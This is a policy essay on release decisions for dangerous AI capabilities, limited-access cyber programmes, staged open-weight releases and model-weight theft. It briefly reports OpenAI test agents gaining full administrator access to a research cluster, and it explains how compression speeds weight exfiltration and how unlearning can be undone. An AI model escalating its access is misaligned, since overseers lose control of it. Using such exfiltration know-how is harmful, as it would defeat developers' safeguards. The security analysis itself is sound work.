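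Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats rivals as one factor in deciding whether a model with dangerous capabilities is safe enough to release. The company reasons that if similar public models have few safeguards, the added risk of releasing its own "is likely low". It can also consider its protection of a model's weights adequate if that protection matches what others give similar models. Those passages do not commit the company to announcing such a judgement or staying ahead of the rival. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

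Anthropic changed its position in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. But earlier versions of the policy also let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change.

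The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally", because if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

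Anthropic says that, whatever rivals do, it will maintain or improve its current protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Only its promise to stop became conditional. If the risk from the industry's systems is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals, it must publish a comparison with them, the benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the company's mission, must both approve.

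Anthropic also promises to delay a model in two situations, but only if the model can largely automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay if necessary to match them. Neither promise covers the situation that the argument about rivals describes, a close race with a careless rival. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

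### When, in how many hands, and with what safeguards

A dangerous capability can be worth delaying even if rivals will inevitably build it. To take invented numbers, suppose attackers with a new capability would carry out 100 serious break-ins a month, and withholding it delays them by nine months. The delay prevents 900 break-ins, even if it changes nothing afterwards. Lambert, who opposes a general ban on open models, calls the 6 to 18 months before open developers reproduce a closed model's capability "a total blessing".

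The Stimson Center essay replies that the time gained by restricting a model is easily wasted, because the money and attention spent on restriction could have gone into repairs. That can happen, but a developer can also restrict a model so that defenders can start repairs before attacks begin, as Anthropic tried to do with Glasswing. Without some delay, both start at the same time.

The danger of a capability also depends on how many people can use it. Lambert guesses that a model the size of Mythos would need around a hundred high-end graphics processors, at about $10,000 a day, so most people could not afford to run it even if it were published. Costs are falling, and the expense would offer little protection against wealthy groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, which the argument from theft is mainly about. But a capability is still less dangerous if fifty organisations can afford it than if fifty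 million people can run it at home.

Two models with the same ability can have different safeguards. Amodei argues that the safeguards a developer builds, and how it tests them, determine whether somebody can use its AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Uren is sceptical, and describes a hacker of modest skill who used two hosted American models to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged a total of ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren concludes that nobody can distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate security work without knowing the user's intent.

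That is a serious objection to safeguards based only on the request. Other limits could still help, because a developer that checks who its customers are has some of the missing context. The hacker used models on general sale, so the case is little evidence of how well a release to a few vetted organisations would work.

A reason to build a capability also doesn't justify deploying it without limits, because building, hosting and publishing a model are separate decisions. The R Street Institute would answer that influence comes from wide distribution. Linux, for example, a free operating system that anyone can modify, runs on more than 96% of the world's top million servers. That is a good argument for open software in general, and perhaps for most open-weight models, but it works badly for a skill like designing a pathogen, because people fear that skill spreading widely.

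### A prediction that can make itself true

Whether rivals build a dangerous capability depends partly on what each developer does itself. Suppose, using made-up figures, that ten rivals each have an independent 30% chance of building it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, so an eleventh developer may see no point in abstaining. But the rivals may be building mainly because they expect everyone else to. If the eleventh developer's restraint, and any agreement it helped bring about, cut each rival's chance to 10%, the total would fall to about 65%. Restraint might have no such effect, but anyone who cites the 97% as a reason not to abstain is assuming that it has none. If all eleven developers assume this, they will all build the capability, and each one's forecast that others will build it will come true.

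In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence prompts others to race. Amodei thinks a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Defenders reply that one company's restraint has little effect on rivals who don't share its worries, least of all on those in another country. Lambert thinks people can influence and steer open models but can't eliminate them. The reply is strongest where rivals are numerous or hostile, and weaker where a few companies watch each other closely and face the same regulators.

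Developers also have more freedom to slow down than the slogan implies. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It did so without an incident or a rival's promise to prompt it. The company says the delay let it move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Six weeks is a short delay, though, and it is easier for a leading company than for one that is behind.

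Not every rival will publish what it builds. The R Street Institute reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, and treats this as a reason for Americans to release open models of their own. But if China imposed such limits, criminals outside China would have fewer strong models to download, and an American decision to withhold a model would prevent more harm.

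## The case for limited access: neither open release nor full withholding

People who favour limited access accept that developers will build dangerous capabilities, but they want access to each one to widen gradually, as tests show how dangerous it is and how well its safeguards work. A developer might give access only to defenders at first, then offer the public a version that refuses risky requests, and publish the weights last or not at all.

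### Amodei's statement on open weights

In July 2026 a new Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Its release prompted the Nvidia letter, and when Anthropic didn't sign, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business. A few days after the letter, Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

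Of the two scenarios Amodei fears, the one that worries him more is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has, then uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Whether that government publishes the weights makes no difference. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

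In the second scenario, people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or the models themselves turn out to be seriously misaligned. Amodei thinks open weights can add risk in this scenario, but he argues that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would prevent neither scenario. The Chinese government would still have its models, and the attackers are unlikely to be the law-abiding American businesses that the restriction would affect.

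He proposes three measures instead:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to overtake American developers without them.
2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He estimates that distillation can bring them within a few months of the leading American models, but not past them.
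3. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The first two measures are mainly about the race with China. The third is the core of the case for limited access, because it makes a model's release depend on test results. Amodei doesn't want anyone to assume before testing that open models are too dangerous, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, as the Nvidia letter does. He suspects that wide access may help attackers more, especially in biology.

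He doesn't say what result would count as a failure or what a developer would have to do after one. The rule's effect on open models would depend on those details. A closed model could pass because its filters block dangerous answers, while an equally capable open model might fail because users can remove its safeguards. The difference in risk might justify that outcome, but the outcome would also benefit a company that sells closed models.

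The tests would also have to be global, and Amodei concedes that this requires China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because they threaten China too. That may be right, but his first measure is meant to keep China behind, which won't make its government more willing to let others test its models.

### Project Glasswing

The best-known attempt at limited access began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The company accepted much of the argument about rivals. It expected similar capabilities to spread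 soon, perhaps to developers who wouldn't deploy them safely, and took this as a reason to give defenders a head start.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They are in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

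By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That is good evidence that they used their head start, but it doesn't show how many flaws they fixed. Anthropic describes checking, reporting and patching as the new bottleneck, and said it would gradually shift its support towards those tasks. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, while about 200 organisations had Mythos.

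OpenAI chose a wider release with more checks on individual users. In February it started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks, and in April it added tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in security. The highest tier included GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was fine-tuned for security work and had fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this approach with Anthropic's view that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely.

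### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic widened access in June by selling the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for everyone and blocked risky requests. Mythos 5, Anthropic said at its release, had safeguards lifted in some areas and was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The company has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2 in the same two forms.

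The public loses little from limited access in much ordinary work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap comes from tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. These are the company's own measurements. Security professionals lose much more, because Fable blocks some of their work.

The pairing limits only what customers can do. Both products run on the same underlying model, so someone who stole the weights behind Fable would also have the dangerous capabilities of Mythos.

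In August Anthropic added a third form of access, in which customers get the model's results but can't instruct it. A company can have Mythos scan its software and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but it can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is much less likely when users never have direct access. That seems right, although a detailed report of a flaw in widely used code would interest attackers too. The arrangement works best if customers scan only code they own, as Anthropic intends.

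### Who qualifies, and what developers check

By late 2026 the three companies had formal programmes for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two, called Blue and Red. Google began with a limited-access pilot in July (Google DeepMind, 2026) and opened the larger Fairwind Program in September. Flynn (2026), Google's vice-president for security, writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that Fairwind gives defenders an "adaptation window" and has more than 650 partners.

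| Programme | Who can apply | What the developer looks at | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID or business details, the applicant's security work, login security | Work on the applicant's own systems, unless Anthropic approves more |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission | The above, plus staff background checks, control of devices and proof of professional testing | Up to 75 users |
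| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | An in-depth review with the US government | Up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity, trustworthiness and intended use | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on the newest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | The same factors, with a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | No use for customers and no resale |
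| Google, Fairwind | Governments, critical services and major technology platforms | The organisation's security history and ethical record | Internal security teams only |

Many of the requirements are meant to keep outsiders from getting in through an approved customer. Anthropic makes customers in its lowest tier replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting such keys. It normally records what users in the programme do so it can look for misuse. Google requires partners to track which employees use its model, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. But applicants to Anthropic vouch for many of their own security measures, so an organisation could get in by overstating how careful it is.

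Approved users still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in every tier. Its security programme also leaves the biology safeguards in place, and life scientists apply through a separate programme. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks for proof of identity and employer, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says a subscription doesn't automatically include the specialist biology model.

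OpenAI also relaxes its safeguards model by model. Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red approval for the newer GPT-6.2 models.

### Releasing open weights in stages

Developers of open-weight models can also grant access by degrees, but only until they publish the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay freely available. A developer could let only approved researchers download a riskier model, much as the UK Biobank shares people's health data with approved scientists. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox without holding the weights. They allow that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

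Limited access is weakest when approved researchers can download the weights, because they could then copy them, and one leak would turn the limited release into an open one. A sandbox avoids this, but it also stops researchers from running the model on their own machines, which is one of the main attractions of open weights.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has a similar scheme. Its authorship is important here, because one of the two organisations behind it is Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. (The other is Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.) The framework sorts models into three zones:

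- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after somebody strips the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts the release or spreads it over stages. For example, it might host the model while it studies whether to publish.
- In the red zone, it suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through its own servers, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that at least one Chinese open-weight developer will delay a release because of dangerous capabilities. But because Z.AI did publish the weights, the delay gave defenders some time without limiting who could eventually have the model.

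Neither proposal sets test scores for assigning models to tiers. The framework recommends a "holistic judgment" of four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope with the harm. It acknowledges that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. For this reason, Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds. Their example is from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure weapons knowledge, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but there was no shared test to check this.

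### Making a leaked copy less useful

Access programmes do nothing once somebody else has the weights. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to make the copy itself less dangerous.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the method with the best evidence. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI cites several recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning on the missing knowledge far better than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But users can still supply the missing information, for example through a search tool, and researchers don't yet know which material produces which skills. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because a model can learn much of what hacking requires from ordinary programming.

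Removing knowledge after training has been less successful. "Unlearning" methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it, and researchers have undone some of the best by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Filtering also takes the capability away from the developer's own vetted customers. Modular training might avoid this. The developer trains selected skills into separate parts of the model and leaves those parts out of the copy it publishes. Amodei cites work on the method by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a promising way to make open models safer. According to the framework, researchers have so far demonstrated it only at small scale. Even if it worked on a large model, it would protect only the published copy. A thief who broke into the developer's servers might find the missing parts there too.

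Developers would like to guard against that kind of theft by encrypting the weights and keeping the key inside approved chips, so that a stolen file would be useless without the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave this idea its lowest rating for technological readiness, meaning that not even a working prototype existed. It gave the same rating to models that nobody can fine-tune for new dangerous skills. It rated ordinary security for weights in the middle, as needing significant effort, and found no technological hurdles to controlled access for a limited set of users.

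The hardware approach shows little sign of having caught up since. The 2026 framework describes encrypted weights as promising but not yet demonstrated on the largest models. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked the work that AI security needs most. Protecting weights and other sensitive components in secure hardware while a model runs came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. The rankings show that experts want both protections, which still have to be built.

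Hardware binding would also do nothing about a rival's open release.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 deals with theft more directly than the other American laws. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. It sets no standard for how strong the protection has to be. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also makes security part of the plan that large developers must publish. The Illinois law adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. An audit could be valuable because developers largely describe their own security under a law like California's.

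Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes a voluntary framework under which companies share their most capable models with the federal government before public release. Because the framework is voluntary, it can't oblige anyone to protect weights. Export controls are a stronger tool, and the government used them against Anthropic in June 2026.

### Leaks

People who worry most about theft object that limited access still leaks, and unauthorised users have already gained access to Mythos. The risk grows with the number of approved organisations. If each had a 1% chance a year of losing control of an account (an invented figure), the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and nearly 100% with 650, the size of Google's programme.

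A stolen account is much less serious than stolen weights, and the developer's records may show what the intruder did. The risk that someone will steal the weights exists as soon as the developer has trained the model, so access programmes do not create it.

### Exclusion

People who worry about concentrated power object that limited access shuts out defenders who need the tools. When Google announced its security model in July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that most organisations would not be allowed to use it and that Google had published no selection criteria.

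An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons Anthropic might refuse an applicant, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access, and the legal environment where the organisation works. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns are sensible, but they could count against an honest hospital or power company because of the country it is in. The US government also helps review every applicant for the top tier, so a foreign operator's access may depend on Washington's opinion as well as Anthropic's.

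Limited access can exclude smaller defenders. An independent researcher can get Anthropic's lowest tier, but not the tier for professional attack testing. To qualify for that tier, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year in business, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, and a skilled newcomer may have none of these.

The companies have partly answered this objection. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days, lets larger customers use Mythos through its scanning product, and in August announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Each change brings in more defenders, but easier approval also helps impostors gain access.

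The US government's June export controls covered only foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone because it had no immediate way to check who was foreign, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. Better identity checks might have let it keep serving Americans. But it would have had to collect ID documents or face scans from many ordinary customers, and foreign defenders would still have lost access.

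## Whether model weights can be stolen, and by whom

Refusals, filters and customer checks protect a model only while its weights stay on the developer's servers. A thief who copies the weights gets past all of them and avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers and outside assessors still use the study's terms to describe how well a company protects its models.

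### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 kinds of attack that could expose a model's weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as cracking a password or exploiting an unpatched flaw. Others work through suppliers or people, such as bribing an engineer. A few involve physical force, up to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets.

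A company that defends well against one method of theft may still be vulnerable to another. Even with excellent network security, it can have its model stolen if someone has left a second copy on a less secure server.

The study sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and defines a security level (SL) for each class. A system at a given level should usually stop attackers in the matching class and every weaker one.

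| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight control over who can use the weights, software that makes copying them hard, two independent layers of security |
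| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely separate network for stored weights, eight layers |

A security level describes the odds of stopping an attack, so if a company faces enough attempts, one may eventually succeed. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought that limiting access so tightly was unnecessary or unworkable.

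RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice couldn't protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This is a particular problem for AI companies, whose models have to be online to serve customers.

### What developers have reached

Leading AI companies are broadly at SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay by Attack Surface AI. Anthropic's own account is similar. It designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, according to a summary on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic says no leading developer meets that higher standard.

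The exception for insiders matters because RAND's SL3 includes them. Anthropic's policy does require protection against insiders, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, so the company apparently expects to stop an ordinary disgruntled employee but not a skilled one with deep access. That may leave Anthropic slightly short of SL3. Insiders can also include people who work for other companies, because a developer that rents servers has to trust some of the cloud provider's staff.

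Other companies have promised to protect model weights, but there is less evidence of what they have done. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists weight protection as a shared element. When AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies, reviewed Google DeepMind's framework, the framework recommended protection at SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capabilities, with SL4 reserved for systems that could do AI research almost without people. The reviewer complained that these were only recommendations, with no details to make them credible and nobody to hold the company to them. Bengio and colleagues point out that some developers have made no public commitment on security at all.

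An audit is better evidence of a company's security than the company's own description or an outsider's estimate. An incident in April 2026 gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic has SL3 fully in place, because RAND's version of SL3 expects suppliers to be as secure as the company itself. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key, and rud.is reports that the key let them reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, and they didn't get near the weights.

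In the other event, test agents at OpenAI gained full administrator access to a research cluster in July. OpenAI reported no theft of weights. But the agents started from inside the company's network, much as a dishonest employee would, and SL3 is supposed to protect against someone who is already inside.

### Working towards the highest levels

According to Mowshowitz, version 3 of Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry reach SL4 and guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Bengio and colleagues think that companies could make some improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated, but that securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about foreign hackers that governments have.

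The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and data-centre operators, are writing a technical plan and a standard for SL5. The first version of the standard concentrates on work that has to start years ahead, such as designing facilities and ordering hardware, so that SL5 can still be reached by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, calls for a US national programme to reach SL5.

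Technical security alone may not be enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank the most important work in AI security, the experts put a national strategy for deterring foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first, ahead of every technical measure. Several of the study's researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI developers. Irregular could profit from some of the other recommendations, such as more auditing, but it has less to gain from a deterrence strategy.

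### Whether a criminal group could do it

SL3 is the lowest of RAND's security levels that should stop organised crime. A serious criminal group that persistently targets one AI company has a good chance of succeeding against SL2, which RAND didn't design to deal with insiders. SL3 would only slow a leading state, by forcing it to take more time and use rarer tools. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 attack methods to be probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for the strongest state attackers. SL4 should stop most of a state's routine operations, but only SL5 is meant to withstand an operation that a leading government treats as a top priority.

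If the leading companies really are at SL3, a criminal group would probably fail to steal their weights by hacking. This is an important reason to doubt that a capable model will inevitably end up with criminals. But the group could instead target any developer with a sufficiently dangerous model, including one that has promised nothing about security.

Attackers may also improve. RAND drew up its classes in 2024, and Nevo expects AI to increasingly help attackers with few resources. A criminal group with a strong hacking model might do what only a state could do when RAND's experts gave their estimates. Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, but according to rud.is, Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than defences.

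Anthropic also argues that stealing a model's weights could become more tempting as developers check customers more closely and limit distillation, because these measures make it harder to get the model's help without its safeguards by other means. A company that tightens customer checks should probably also spend more on protecting its weights.

A group that stole a model's weights would still have to run the model. Lambert thinks a model the size of Mythos would need about a hundred high-end graphics processors. A wealthy group could rent them, but renting would create records that police could follow.

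### From a state to criminals

States are the most likely to steal a leading model, and they may want unreleased ones. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that the greatest risk to the United States is that China steals the systems AI companies use internally, since these are ahead of anything they sell. Anthropic's August report described an internal model that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

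A government that stole weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, because sharing them would reveal the theft and give away the advantage. But its copy would give criminals a second place to steal from, and it might guard the weights less carefully than the developer did. Intelligence agencies have lost similar secrets before. RAND lists breaches at several American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which lost the Windows attack tool that hackers published in 2017. That same year, WikiLeaks published what it described as the CIA's hacking tools.

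If a government hired outside hackers to steal a model, one of them could keep a copy and sell it. A government might also give a model to a criminal group or militia that works for it, although it would then have little control over what the group did.

A stolen model's capabilities could spread even if its weights never leaked to the public. The Cipher Brief piece predicts that Chinese companies would use a stolen model to train smaller and cheaper ones. If a company then published the weights of one of these models, criminals could download it and gain some of the original's abilities without knowing about the theft. But the published model might be weaker in exactly the skills that make the stolen one dangerous, and the company could leave those skills out.

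All of these routes are conjecture so far, since no public case shows a state's stolen AI model reaching criminals. The NSA leak suggests it could happen, but hacking tools spread more easily than a leading AI model because they are much smaller and anyone with an ordinary computer can use them.

### Why size protects weights

The weights of a leading model are so large that copying them over a network takes time, which gives the defender a chance to notice. The leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending that much data takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

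A developer can make theft harder by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Anthropic lists such limits among its protections. RAND's SL4 goes further and builds the limit into the hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't remove it. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the idea was extremely useful and didn't get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought it did little good and a lot of harm.

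The size of model weights does not protect them from theft by an insider, because a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Companies need other measures against insiders, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights.

A model's size also protects it less than the arithmetic suggests, because thieves can compress the weights before transferring them, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, but they can't compress it very much, because the compressed version has to work well immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. The paper estimates that thieves could make the file 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality, which would shorten a theft from months to days. Sixteen-fold compression would cut the nine days in the example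 above to about 14 hours.

A shorter theft is also much more likely to succeed. The study assumes that the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, so if the copying takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* were 5%, a figure used here only for illustration, a 100-day theft would succeed less than 1% of the time. If compression cut the theft to just over six days, it would succeed about 73% of the time.

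Brown and colleagues measured performance after repair only in models far smaller than the leading ones. They found signs that larger models are easier to compress, but a leading model might still lose its most advanced skills. They also assumed that the thief had already broken into a server and reached unencrypted weights, so their results concern how long a defender has to react after a break-in. An SL3 company should prevent most break-ins by criminals.

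They tested several defences and preferred watermarking, which hides a mark in the weights so that the owner can later identify a stolen copy. Watermarking takes few resources, and the mark is fairly hard to remove. It can't stop a theft, but it might deter a company that wanted to sell a stolen model or claim it as its own. It would do little to deter a criminal group that ran the model in private.

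### What thieves have taken so far

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public in 2026. Thieves and hackers have stolen many other things from AI companies, and news reports about "stolen AI" don't always specify what was taken.

Internal documents can help a competitor, but they don't contain a working model. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how the company designed its technology. Documents about Anthropic's Mythos leaked in March 2026, before the company announced the model (Curry, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*).

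Stolen source code can show a rival how a company trains and runs its models, but the rival would still need the data and computing power to produce its own weights. A criminal group called TeamPCP stole source code from the French developer Mistral after planting malicious software in a free toolkit that many programmers use. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group took about 450 code repositories, about five gigabytes in all, and offered them for about $25,000. The group threatened to publish everything if nobody bought them within a week.

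Mistral confirmed the breach but said its core code wasn't affected and the intruders hadn't compromised its hosted services, user data or research environments. Five gigabytes is only about 0.5% of the size of a leading open-weight model, and takes little more than an hour to send at 10 megabits per second. The low price is another hint that the group had nothing as valuable as a leading model. Two alleged members of TeamPCP were under arrest in Australia by the end of August 2026, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026).

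Stolen credentials, such as passwords and access keys, are dangerous mainly because of the access they give. A thief may use them to run a hosted model at somebody else's expense, or to move deeper into a company's systems until they can reach the weights, though the owner can cancel a stolen key.

Fireworks, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses, lost credentials and customer data in two break-ins in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the first, a well-known criminal group seeking money took account details, billing information and credentials. Later that month, intruders got in through a cloud provider that hosted some of the company's development machines, and reached internal data, invoices, datasets and what Fireworks called other AI-related data.

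That last phrase is vague, and Fireworks didn't mention weights. If the intruders copied any, the damage would depend on which ones. One customer, Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which anybody can download for free. A private model that a customer had fine-tuned for its own business would be more valuable.

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, though nobody has confirmed a theft. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. These leaks show that developers can lose control of weights without a sophisticated attack.

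### Insiders

Employees may be able to steal weights that an outside hacker can't reach, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major source of risk. The Cipher Brief piece mentions a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. Trade secrets can include designs, code and business plans as well as weights, so the charge alone doesn't show that the case involved weights.

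An employee can take a model's design more easily than its weights. RAND points out that a description of the model's structure is small enough for an engineer to remember, and that many researchers and engineers need to know it. Few of them need to copy the weights, even if they use the model every day, so a company can have them work through software that never gives them the whole file. That restriction is one of SL3's main requirements, but it doesn't protect a design that engineers already know.

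This makes theft of know-how more likely than theft of weights, and the two help different groups. A rival company with its own data centres can use a stolen design to build a better model, but a criminal group could do little with it because it would still have to pay for the training.

### What the absence of known thefts proves

The lack of public cases doesn't show that nobody has stolen a model, because a careful thief would stay quiet. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about never became public. Skilled intruders often stay inside a network for years before anyone notices them. A developer that discovered a theft might also keep it secret to protect its reputation, or because a government asked it to.

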